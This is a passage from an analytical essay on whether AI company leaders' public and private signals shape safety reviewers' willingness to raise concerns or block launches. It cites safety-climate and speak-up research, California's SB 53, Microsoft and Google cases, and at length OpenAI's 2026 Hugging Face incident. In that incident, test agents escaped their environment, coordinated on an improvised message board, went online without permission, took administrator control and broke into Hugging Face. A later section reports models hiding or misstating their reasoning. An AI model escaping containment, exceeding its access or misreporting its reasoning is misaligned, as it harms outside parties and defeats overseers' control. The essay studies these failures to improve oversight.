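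Zohar and Polachek tested whether changing this everyday talk would change conduct at a plant that built steel and aluminium sections for large structures. Its 364 manufacturing workers belonged to 26 teams, each with a supervisor. The researchers randomly chose 13 supervisors to receive feedback and 13 to receive none, but one supervisor chosen for feedback refused because he was about to retire, so his team swapped groups with another. Students phoned seven to nine workers in each team at random times and asked how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed in their latest conversation with the supervisor. Each supervisor in the feedback group then spent 30 to 45 minutes with a graduate student, looking at a bar chart of the answers and choosing a target for each bar. The researchers repeated the calls and feedback sessions six weeks later.

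The table gives the averages. The figures for supervisors' talk compare the two rounds of phone calls, and the others compare measurements taken before and after the whole programme.

| Measure and scale | Teams whose supervisor got feedback | Other teams |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of safety in the supervisor's talk (1–3) | 1.84 → 2.78 | 1.68 → 1.89 |
| Importance of speed in the supervisor's talk (1–3) | 2.27 → 1.41 | 2.38 → 2.32 |
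| Safety climate (1–5) | 3.32 → 3.93 | 3.19 → 3.29 |
| Workers' own reports of safe behaviour (1–5) | 2.81 → 3.20 | 2.75 → 2.93 |
| Outside auditors' safety score (1–10) | 6.01 → 7.79 | 6.23 → 6.09 |

The auditors' scores are the most persuasive evidence. Workers knew that the project was about safety and may have answered their questionnaires accordingly, but the two auditors didn't know which teams had received feedback. The teams with feedback gained about 1.9 points more than the others, or roughly one and a half times the standard deviation of the scores beforehand. That is a surprisingly large effect for at most an hour and a half of conversation with each supervisor. However, the study had only 26 teams, and the published averages for talk about teamwork include values below 1 on a scale that starts at 1, so that item was measured or reported incorrectly.

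The change in how supervisors talked is a better explanation than stricter policing of their teams. The researchers also asked how much supervisors watched for mistakes and broken rules, and the average score hardly moved, from 2.78 to 2.81. The supervisors may still have changed other habits that nobody asked about.

The trial offers less support for the power of public statements. At the project's opening meeting, the manufacturing manager, a member of senior management, told all 26 supervisors, from both groups, that the project would help them give safety more importance in their daily communication. In the first round of calls, before anyone had received feedback, workers in both groups still reported that speed seemed more important to their supervisors than safety. Nobody recorded workers' views before the meeting, so the announcement may have done some good. But supervisors evidently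 needed to see their own workers' answers before they changed much.

The trial also doesn't show how long such changes last, because the company changed owners and Zohar and Polachek had to cancel their one-year follow-up. They acknowledge that they worked only with the lowest level of management. They expected similar changes among senior managers to filter down, but did not test this. In an earlier programme, described by Zohar (2002) in *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, managers one level up received the same feedback about supervisors and used it in their own communication, but these managers were still far below a chief executive. Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn (2018) identify the focus on supervisors as a gap in this research in *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, a field experiment in health care.

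For a safety reviewer at an AI company, the equivalent of the plant supervisor is probably the head of the safety team. If the trial's findings apply there too, what that person says in a routine meeting could matter more than the chief executive's interview the day before. The head of safety might cancel much of the interview's effect by telling the team to ignore it and finish the tests. But a head of safety who starts asking how soon the tests will be done would pass the interview's message on, even without being told to.

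### Why praise for safety has little effect

MIT Sloan Management Review's *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* reported that more than 80% of the nearly 700 large companies it studied published official corporate values on their websites. Volkswagen and Wells Fargo both said they valued ethics or integrity before their scandals.

Guiso and two colleagues tested whether such declarations correlate with anything measurable. In 2011, they went through the websites of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, and found that 70% advertised integrity or something close to it. These firms were no more profitable than the others, had no higher stock market valuations, and faced class-action suits about as often. Their customers were somewhat more satisfied, but this may only reflect that companies write these pages for customers. *The Value of Corporate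 Values* (2011), an earlier draft of the study, reported that the advertised values were uncorrelated with those of the firms' employees, and even with those of their managers.

This looks like good evidence for the view that staff ignore leaders' public talk. But it concerns talk that costs nothing and that nearly everyone produces. The reviewer's bet shows why that matters. Suppose that 95% of leaders who would back a refusal say that safety comes first, and that 85% of leaders who would override one say it too. (Both figures are invented.) A reviewer who starts with q at 0.6 and hears the phrase should revise it to

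q = (0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.85) = 0.57 / 0.91 ≈ 0.63

A reviewer learns almost nothing from hearing a leader praise safety, because leaders are expected to praise it. Staff learn more when a leader belittles a safety rule, because that is unexpected. In the earlier example, q fell from 0.6 to 0.27 after the chief executive told a conference to "ship it". So a chief executive who undercuts the review probably can't repair the damage with a speech about responsibility a month later, and would do more by accepting an inconvenient refusal.

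Guiso and colleagues also obtained survey answers from 410,521 full-time employees at 679 firms. The surveys came from the Great Place to Work Institute, which ranks employers and surveys the staff of companies that apply for its list. Employees rated the statement "Management's actions match its words" from 1 to 5, along with another about whether management was honest and ethical. Perceived integrity did correlate with firm performance. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived integrity went with an increase of 0.19 standard deviations in Tobin's q, which compares a firm's market value with the value of its assets, and of 0.09 standard deviations in profitability.

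These correlations are modest and come from firms that volunteered for a ranking of good employers, and success may make managers look honest. Contented employees also tend to rate everything highly, so the researchers adjusted for answers to "This is a physically safe place to work", a statement they took to be unrelated to integrity. That was reasonable for a study of profits. But if Zohar is right, employees' sense of safety depends partly on whether managers mean what they say, so the adjustment may have removed some of the effect that matters for safety staff.

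Perceived integrity was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at listed firms than at similar private ones. Guiso and colleagues suggest that this is partly because listed firms have to address shareholders and employees at once. This is again a correlation, but it fits the case of the overheard remark to investors. A chief executive may not be able to give investors and the safety team different messages for long.

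### When words and deeds match

Tony Simons, who studies management, uses the term behavioural integrity for how well followers think a leader's words match their deeds. Leaders who believe they keep their word can therefore still score badly. In *How Leader Alignment of Words and Deeds Affects Followers*, Simons, Leroy and colleagues (2015) pooled earlier research and found that behavioural integrity is associated with better performance and better attitudes towards the leader. Their results are consistent with behavioural integrity improving performance both by raising followers' opinion of the leader and by giving them a clearer idea of what the leader wants.

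Behavioural integrity, the match between a leader's words and deeds, helps a reviewer only if the words favour the review. A chief executive who says that speed comes first, and then promotes people for speed, has high behavioural integrity. Staff know what the chief executive wants, and a reviewer with a veto will probably not use it.

A chief executive may approve a written safety framework and then say something different on a podcast. If the launch goes ahead over the reviewers' doubts, the chief executive has broken the promise in the framework but kept the one on the podcast, so it isn't obvious which statement to judge the launch against. Effron, O'Connor and colleagues (2018) set out a model of why audiences react differently to such contradictions. They advise leaders to anticipate and manage the consequences of a mismatch between words and deeds instead of trying to avoid every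 one. A chief executive who has to hurry one release might follow that advice by explaining why it is an exception and which rule still applies next time, which would give staff a reason not to assume that later releases will be handled the same way.

The research closest to a safety reviewer's work comes from hospitals. Nurses have to follow safety protocols and are also supposed to speak up when someone has broken one. These duties can conflict, because a head nurse who is strict about protocols may make nurses afraid to admit mistakes. Leroy, Dierynck and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral integrity for safety, priority of safety, psychological safety, and patient safety*, asked whether head nurses could ease the conflict by acting in line with what they said about safety.

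*Patient safety improves when leaders walk safety talk*, an article in Infection Control Today, describes a survey of 54 nursing teams, each with a head nurse and at least three nurses. The nurses answered anonymously, using a sealed box or envelope, and the researchers looked at treatment errors six months later. Teams whose nurses saw the head nurse's words and actions on safety match gave safety a higher priority and had more psychological safety, meaning that people felt able to speak up without being punished or humiliated.

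Nurses reported fewer errors on teams that gave safety a higher priority, presumably because they made fewer, and more errors on teams with more psychological safety, presumably because they hid fewer. A hospital that counted only the reports could therefore mistake a frightened team for a careful one. Similarly, a reviewer who has never refused a launch may have had no reason to refuse one, or may have been afraid to.

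Nurses resemble safety reviewers more than factory workers or Brazilian voters do, since they are trained professionals accountable for applying a technical standard. The six-month gap makes it less likely that the errors shaped the survey answers. However, nobody assigned head nurses to teams at random, and a good team may both think well of its head nurse and take good care of its patients. The head nurse is also a direct superior whom the nurses see every shift. Reporting a mistake is uncomfortable, but it doesn't stop everyone else's work the way refusing a launch does.

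### From good conduct to refusing a launch

Most of these researchers measured everyday conduct, such as staying at home or working safely. A reviewer's refusal to approve a launch involves different motives. People in Brazil were tired of staying in, and participants in the laboratory earned more by cheating, so a leader's words gave them an excuse for something they already had reason to do. A reviewer who believes that a model is dangerous doesn't want to sign, so the chief executive's words would have to overcome that reluctance. This is one reason to expect a speech to have less effect on a convinced reviewer than on the public.

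Many reviewers are unsure, however, because safety tests often leave real doubt, and a tired, unsure reviewer may be as open to an excuse as anyone else. The findings also apply fairly well to people who have no veto. A product manager who has to supply documents, leave time for outside experts to attack the model and answer awkward questions would usually prefer to do less of all three. If the chief executive publicly calls the review a relic, the manager has an excuse to do less.

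Changes in routine review work would be easier to study than refusals, which are rare. A company could classify its leaders' public remarks as they are made, without looking at what followed. It could then compare, before and after each remark, how many extra tests reviewers requested, how many conditions they attached to approvals, and how late the product teams' evidence arrived. Late evidence may be the most important of these measures. A reviewer who gets half the test results the night before a launch can be as willing to object as ever but have no case to make, particularly at a company that expects reviewers to prove that the product isn't ready, as NASA expected Thiokol to do the evening before the Challenger launch.

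## What happens when safety staff raise a concern

A reviewer who gets the evidence in time still has to persuade someone to act on it. Suppose an engineer testing Heron, the imaginary OpenAI model, sees it reach a part of the company's network that it shouldn't be able to access. She might not mention it. She might tell her manager, who tells a director that the tests have been "a bit noisy", so the executive who approves the launch hears nothing alarming. Or the executive might read the engineer's own account, understand it and launch anyway.

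When an engineer never raises a concern, the problem is silence. Silence is also part of the problem when a concern is weakened on its way up because a manager left out the worrying part. But it isn't the problem when an executive receives the warning and sets it aside. Encouraging staff to speak up will therefore do little good if executives already receive most warnings intact and reject them.

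A rejected concern leaves an email and a softened one leaves several versions of the same warning, but a concern that nobody raised leaves no record. Journalists and investigators therefore find rejected warnings much more easily than concerns that nobody raised, so public cases probably overstate how often executives ignore staff and understate how often staff say nothing.

### Why people keep quiet

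The people who decide on a launch usually sit several levels above the people who test the product. James Detert and Linda Treviño interviewed 89 employees of a multinational high-technology company for *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (2010), a study of how such distant leaders affect people's willingness to speak up. When employees explained why they spoke up or kept quiet, they talked about both their immediate supervisors and leaders two to five levels above them. Both groups affected whether speaking up seemed safe and worth the trouble.

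In the reviewer's bet, speaking up feels unsafe when K, what the reviewer stands to lose by refusing and being overruled, is high, and pointless when q, the chance that a refusal would stand, is low. Although changing how immediate supervisors talked was enough to improve safety in the metalworking trial, it may not be enough when a launch is at stake. A head of safety can make it safe for her team to bring her bad news, but she can't make it worthwhile if everyone knows that she can't delay a launch and that the person who can isn't interested.

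The interviews show more clearly that staff watch senior leaders than how much those leaders affect what staff do. They come from one company, and people can misjudge their own motives. An employee may find it easier to blame a distant executive than to admit to being timid.

Detert and Amy Edmondson looked at a different source of silence in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), which reports four studies. They began with 190 interviews at a large company and found that people followed unspoken rules about when speaking up is risky or improper. They identified five of these rules:

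- The boss probably feels ownership of the current way of doing things and will take criticism of it personally.
- Don't raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Don't go over your boss's head.
- Don't embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will damage your career.

In later surveys, people who held these beliefs more strongly reported staying silent more, even after the researchers controlled for other influences on silence. The surveys had to rely on self-reports because silence is hard to observe directly.

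Detert and Edmondson argue that people learn such rules from a lifetime of dealing with authority and carry them from job to job. This counts partly against the argument's first premise, that leaders' public signals change what staff expect. An engineer who already believes that objecting ruins careers will stay quiet whether or not the chief executive gives speeches that discourage objections. A leader who wants to hear objections has to contradict the rules openly, and probably more than once.

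The rule about needing solid data seems especially harmful in AI safety, because the first sign of a dangerous capability may be a single strange log entry. Roger Boisjoly had the same difficulty before the Challenger launch, when he could not quantify his concern. The rule against going over the boss's head is nearly as harmful, since most escalation channels exist to let people do that.

Most employees who speak up do so voluntarily, but safety reviewers are paid to find problems, so they are unlikely to say nothing. They probably more often understate a problem. A reviewer can file the required report but describe an alarming result as "worth monitoring", leaving the reader to decide how worried to be.

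### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The case is an unusually well-documented example of people inside an AI company noticing a problem early. The launch schedule played a part, although a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of the damage.

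The earliest known warning came months before the break-in, when two employees emailed top executives that they were worried about how OpenAI was monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times saw the messages. According to its report, carried by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), executives answered that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees said OpenAI added no security protocols afterwards.

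The employees sent an unsoftened warning to executives with the power to act, who replied with a reason for not acting. How badly that reflects on the executives depends on what the employees asked for, because a general worry is easier to put off than a request to switch on a particular monitor. The employees were at least worried about the right thing. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that monitors OpenAI's promises to regulators, pointed out that the company later acknowledged that its tools for checking a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

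OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the Times report (杨, 2026). Employees told the Times that the president, Greg Brockman, and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most everyday security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved. If so, Altman's public remarks would have been a poor guide to how a security warning would fare, and Brockman's most recent email would have been a better one. The Times also quoted Joshua Saxe, technology chief of a security company, who thought OpenAI's security was about what one would expect from a lab that had grown very fast and cared more about beating its rivals than strengthening its infrastructure. His view supports the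 rival explanation that competition decides how a company treats its reviewers.

The next sign came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent (a model working through a task by itself) posting to a message board that agents had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. The team also saw agents using the internet without permission. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the board's existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders who handled a related security incident in July. So either the team didn't report what it had found, or the information was lost or weakened as it was passed up.

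On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity on the research network. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. They found that agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the test run "was not required".

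The on-call staff may not have seen an agent breaking into something during the test as an emergency, because ExploitGym exists to find out whether models can break into things. In Vaughan's account of the O-rings, engineers similarly saw each new bit of damage as more of what they had already decided to accept. If the staff saw the break-in that way, they had no concern to suppress. This explanation is simpler than pressure from above, though the executives' earlier answer about release dates may well have had some influence.

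Heavy activity by the agents disabled part of the research infrastructure late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that somebody or something had gained administrator-level control of the affected service. They took the service offline, removed the credentials the agents had been using, and rebuilt it. OpenAI restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

The people leading this response did not know about the message board or didn't understand what it meant, even though OpenAI's own responders had described it only eight days earlier, when they looked into the June alert. It was the most important information for the restart. A note filed with the wrong team would have been enough to cause this failure, without anyone acting out of fear or ambition.

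By 8 July, agents were back on the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face reported the intrusion publicly on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, realised on 20 July that its own models were responsible, and disclosed this on 21 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the company as missing several warning signs and failing to act on them. OpenAI largely concedes this but says the signs are clearer in hindsight. That is reasonable for the message board, which was a strange thing to find, but less convincing for the emails, since the employees had pointed out the gap in monitoring beforehand.

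Outsiders have checked the later part of the story more thoroughly than the earlier part. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate only the events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That leaves out the emails, the discovery in May, the June decision not to stop the run, and the discussion that led up to the restart. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped OpenAI validate key findings, but the public still depends mostly on OpenAI's account of who knew what in May and June. OpenAI (2026) said when it disclosed the break-in that the board's Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier trouble.

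The case offers only limited support for the argument about public signals. The executives' answer about the schedule was private, and the two employees had already spoken up when they received it. The answer may have discouraged them from writing again, but they still talked to a newspaper. The case does show that an AI company can have willing staff, working alarms and reporting channels, and still carry on with a test that several people had reason to stop.

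OpenAI's planned remedies suggest that it reached a similar diagnosis. It is writing an escalation protocol that will list which model behaviours staff must escalate, such as attempts to get around security controls or unauthorised coordination between agents, and set a response for each level of severity. It will also clarify who may pause or end a test and who approves a restart. Fixed triggers should help with decisions like the one in June, because on-call staff would no longer have to judge whether odd behaviour was serious enough to pass on. They would have helped the two employees much less, since their concern reached top leaders without any protocol.

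### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, for which Korbak had been METR's technical contact. Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Days earlier, OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers voiced concerns. These events gave staff very different evidence about how the company treats people who raise safety problems.

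On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They argued that the abrupt dismissals were making their former colleagues afraid to speak. Before the dismissals, they wrote, staff could raise concerns, disagree openly and consult outside safety organisations. They argued that if conduct that was normal in September was now grounds for dismissal, everyone at the company was "left guessing where the line is".

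They also answered the accusations they had heard:

- All three denied leaking information to The Information, a technology news site that had reported on a supposed new model design that would be harder to monitor.
- Korbak said he had tried to follow OpenAI's policies on outside contacts while the company was still developing them during the investigation.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models monitorable. He said that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
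- Wang said that OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI disputed their version. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the company described a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR. Korbak, however, says OpenAI told him in conversation, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR.

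The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right, and both sides may be partly right. People investigating an unprecedented incident alongside outsiders could easily break a rule while trying to do their jobs well, especially when the company is still writing the rules. OpenAI may also know of violations it can't discuss without revealing the information it wants to protect.

The effect on the remaining staff depends more on what they believe than on who is right. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, a researcher who knows only that three colleagues lost their jobs over "sensitive information" can't tell which acts were the problem, so the prudent response is to avoid METR altogether. K in the reviewer's bet has gone up by an unknown amount, and for a much wider range of conduct than the company may have intended to punish. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to tell staff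 exactly what they may share with outside evaluators and who has to approve it. Doing so could reduce the effect on staff without publishing anyone's personnel file.

If Wang reported her own mistake within minutes, as she says, and OpenAI dismissed her partly over the email, her colleagues could reasonably conclude that they shouldn't report theirs. This would fit the study of nursing teams, in which nurses who felt safe reported more errors. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that the email was a reason for her dismissal.

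The dismissals also came soon after Altman publicly committed OpenAI, on 12 September, to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. If Korbak's account is correct, staff heard their chief executive welcome outside evaluators and then saw the company dismiss the person who dealt with them most. They would probably give the dismissal more weight than the promise. According to WNYC's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI says it has not abandoned the commitment.

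The letter's warm description of OpenAI's earlier culture could be consistent with the Times report, even though the two seem to conflict at first. Employees may well have been free to raise concerns that executives could then ignore.

### Has anyone measured a chilling effect?

A chilling effect occurs when people stop saying things they are allowed to say because they fear the consequences. The letter is evidence that three former employees believed this was happening at OpenAI. They knew the company well and presumably still had friends there, but they had just lost their jobs and could no longer watch their colleagues at work.

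To show a chilling effect, someone would need evidence that staff raised fewer concerns after the dismissals than they would have raised otherwise. It is difficult to estimate how many they would have raised otherwise. Suppose OpenAI's safety staff filed 40 concerns in September and 25 in October (invented figures). The drop could be due to fear, fewer test runs in October, or an unusually busy September after the Hugging Face incident.

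Several comparisons would help separate these explanations. If Anthropic's staff filed as many concerns in October as in September, a general change in the industry would be a less likely cause. If OpenAI's staff kept reporting problems internally but contacted METR half as often, that would point fairly specifically to the dismissals, because the dispute is largely about contact with outsiders. A shift from signed reports to anonymous ones would also suggest fear, even if the total stayed the same. A company could plant a few known flaws in its test results every quarter and count how many its staff report, since it otherwise wouldn't know how many flaws there were to find.

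Nobody appears to have published such a measurement. OpenAI has the records to make one, and an outside evaluator with the kind of access Altman promised could do it more credibly. A survey asking staff whether they feel able to speak would be cheaper, but it would have to start before the next controversial dismissal to be of much use. Frightened people also may not trust a survey run by their employer.

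For now, the best public evidence is indirect and mixed. Before the dismissals, 394 OpenAI employees put their names to *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition published in July that asks for help to slow AI development deliberately, according to the three researchers' letter. After the dismissals, employees of AI companies continued to tell a journalist that they were worried, but anonymously.

### Doubts about unreleased models

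That journalist was Madison Mills of Axios. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who told her that the models had become very hard to contain or control in tests, and that some of the most advanced ones hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Some employees thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

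Researchers and other employees with direct knowledge of what releasing the models could mean told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Several people at leading AI companies also felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. These accounts are close to a direct report of a low q. But they come from people who chose to speak to a journalist, and two dozen sources across two companies and the wider research community can't show how common the view is. We also can't tell from their willingness to talk to Axios whether they said the same things to their managers.

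The report fits the argument poorly because the leaders of both companies had recently been calling for caution. Altman had praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development, calling it the most important thing the company had published in a while. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued publicly for pacing frontier AI development. If leaders' public signals determine what staff expect, these employees should have been more confident that their leaders would back a refusal.

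Staff may discount cautious statements in particular, just as they would discount routine praise for safety. This interpretation seems more plausible than the advertising objection, which is that staff ignore what leaders say in public. A call for industry-wide limits also depends on rivals agreeing, so it is weak evidence of what an executive would do alone with a finished model and a launch date.

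In reply, OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more time for security, and that it might hold back in future even if that put it at a disadvantage. A delay is better evidence than a promise, but neither company's example shows what happens when a reviewer objects and the chief executive disagrees.

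Some people at the companies favour keeping the strongest models for internal use, where a veto over launches wouldn't apply. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one.

### What California's law protects

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), usually known as SB 53, has barred developers of the most advanced AI models from retaliating against certain employees, including safety staff, who report serious risks. It also forbids contracts and policies that would prevent those employees from reporting such risks.

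The protection covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act also requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. Employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague who also works on these risks and has the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

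Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who uses it gets monthly updates on the investigation. The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter, excluding any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. This should reduce softening, because a warning can reach the board without passing through managers who would prefer to phrase it more gently. Directors should also already have some of the figures they need to check for a chilling effect.

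An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate and independent reasons. This demanding standard is useful when the employer says the punishment was for a breach of confidentiality and the employee says it was for the warning. To win such a case, the company needs good records of the breach.

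The act's protection has considerable limits, starting with its definition of catastrophic risk. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must be that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who rightly thinks that a test has too little monitoring may still struggle to show reasonable cause to expect harm on that scale. The act allows employees to report to people with authority over them, as the two who emailed OpenAI's executives did, but whether it would have protected those two depends on their jobs and on how serious a danger they could reasonably foresee. A product engineer who noticed the same problem would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected breaches of the law.

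SB 53's list of permitted recipients is also short, and includes neither METR nor journalists. If OpenAI did dismiss Korbak for the way he communicated with METR, the act would not protect those communications, however important they were for safety. The three researchers made no claim under the act in their letter. The act also would not protect Axios's sources for what they told Mills, which may be one reason she didn't name them.

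The act could usefully persuade a nervous reviewer to put a concern in writing, but it doesn't help the warning succeed, because an executive can read the concern and still launch on schedule without retaliating against anyone.

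## Launch decisions compared with what leaders had said

A protected warning changes little if the executive who reads it launches on schedule anyway. Comparing what companies launched with what their leaders had said beforehand tests the argument more directly. If leaders weaken reviewers by undercutting them in public, a launch that follows a leader's talk of speed should get a weaker review than one that follows talk of caution.

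Leaders' statements have to come before the launch decision, and the order is easy to get wrong without checking the dates. It also helps to compare each company's launch decisions with its own decisions at other times. Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, differ in so many ways that their leaders' speeches could hardly explain why one launches more carefully than the other.

### Microsoft, 2002 to 2024

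On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman and chief software architect, emailed the whole company about what he called trustworthy computing. When new features conflicted with fixing security problems, he wrote, "we need to choose security". Within weeks Microsoft stopped most development work on Windows so that engineers could take security training and search their code for flaws. Gates reported that July that the effort had involved 8,500 engineers and cost more than $100 million. The halt lasted nearly twice the 30 days he had expected.

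The halt came a few weeks after Gates's email and matched what he had written. But that is little time to plan a halt for 8,500 people, so Gates was probably announcing a policy that he and the Windows managers had already settled on. The Code Red and Nimda worms, which had spread through Microsoft's software the year before, also gave him a reason for both the email and the halt. The halt still gave staff evidence, which the email alone couldn't, that Gates meant what he wrote, since he probably wouldn't have spent $100 million otherwise.

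Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for major risks before public release. In 2022 Microsoft tried out GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, on Bing users in India. It did so without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation from April 2026. Microsoft called this a test, but it was a launch because the users were outside the company.

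The breach had few visible consequences. Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board, heard about it when an employee pulled her aside after a meeting, according to a New Yorker passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Sam Altman had briefed the board for hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that it was "kind of completely ignored". Daniel Kokotajlo, another former researcher, cited it in a 2024 New York Times article, carried by the NZ Herald, as an example of how rarely OpenAI's safety protocols slowed anything down. Microsoft told the Times that the model in India wasn't GPT-4, and didn't confirm that it was until after the New Yorker published its article, as Madhyamam noted.

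Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told The Verge on 7 February 2023, the day Microsoft unveiled its Bing chatbot, that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google. The remark could not have caused the India test, which came first. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* dated the public test to November 2022 and found that users were already complaining. Fortune (2023) also placed Indian users' encounters with the chatbot months before it became notorious in the United States. It is less clear when testing began, because Microsoft told Semafor that it had been trying a chat feature in India since late 2020, using earlier models. But the accounts of the GPT-4 test all date it to 2022.

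Nadella's remark also came too late to affect the launch he was celebrating. The Verge, citing a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to go slowly with GPT-4 in Bing because the chatbot might give inaccurate and strange answers. Microsoft went ahead. Within days users found that the chatbot could insult them, lie and sulk, and Microsoft restricted it.

A private signal fits the dates better. In October 2022 a Microsoft vice president, John Montgomery, told a team that worked on AI ethics that the pressure from Nadella and the chief technology officer to get OpenAI's newest models to customers was "very, very high", according to a recording that the newsletter Platformer described in March 2023. The meeting was about a month before the complaints from India. It doesn't prove that the pressure caused anyone to skip the Deployment Safety Board, but staff could learn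 what Nadella wanted without waiting for an interview.

On 3 May 2024 Nadella sent staff an instruction very similar to Gates's, and Microsoft published it. He wrote that anyone choosing between security and another priority should "do security", even if that meant holding back new features. Like Gates, he was writing after security problems. A month earlier, a US government review board had blamed Microsoft's security culture for a break-in in which Chinese hackers read American officials' email. Microsoft also announced that part of its senior executives' pay would depend on progress in security, which made the memo harder to dismiss than most praise for safety.

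Seventeen days later Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that would save screenshots every few seconds and make them searchable. It was due on 18 June. Outside security researchers obtained early versions and showed that an attacker who had broken into a computer could easily copy the saved screenshots. On 7 June Microsoft made the feature optional and strengthened its encryption. On 13 June it postponed the general release and said volunteer testers would get the feature first. The same day, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, answered a congressional committee's questions about the company's security failures.

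The views of Microsoft's own reviewers on Recall are not public. They may have approved it, objected and lost, or never seen it. Either way, the company still announced an insecure feature less than three weeks after an unusually firm instruction from its chief executive. The instruction may have helped afterwards, because critics could quote Nadella's words back at Microsoft. If so, a leader's public commitment can have an effect through outsiders even if it doesn't make reviewers more confident, and the argument about reviewers' expectations doesn't account for this.

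Gates and Nadella wrote nearly the same thing. Gates followed it with what was then the most expensive pause in Microsoft's history, or close to it, while Nadella followed it with a product launch that outsiders had to stop. Their wording therefore can't explain why the outcomes differed.

### Google's Bard

Google's tone changed quickly. In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told an all-staff meeting that the company had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because it had more reputation to lose, CNBC reported. On 6 February 2023 the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced a chatbot, Bard, and promised to open it to the public "in the coming weeks". Microsoft unveiled its own chatbot the next day. Bard opened to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

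In between, two of Google's AI reviewers recommended against launching Bard because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements, The New York Times reported that April. According to the Times, Jen Gennai, the director who received their risk assessment, removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai disputed this, telling the paper that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. She said the reviewers were not supposed to say whether to launch Bard because it was an experiment. She told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders from product, research and business, and that they had made the decision.

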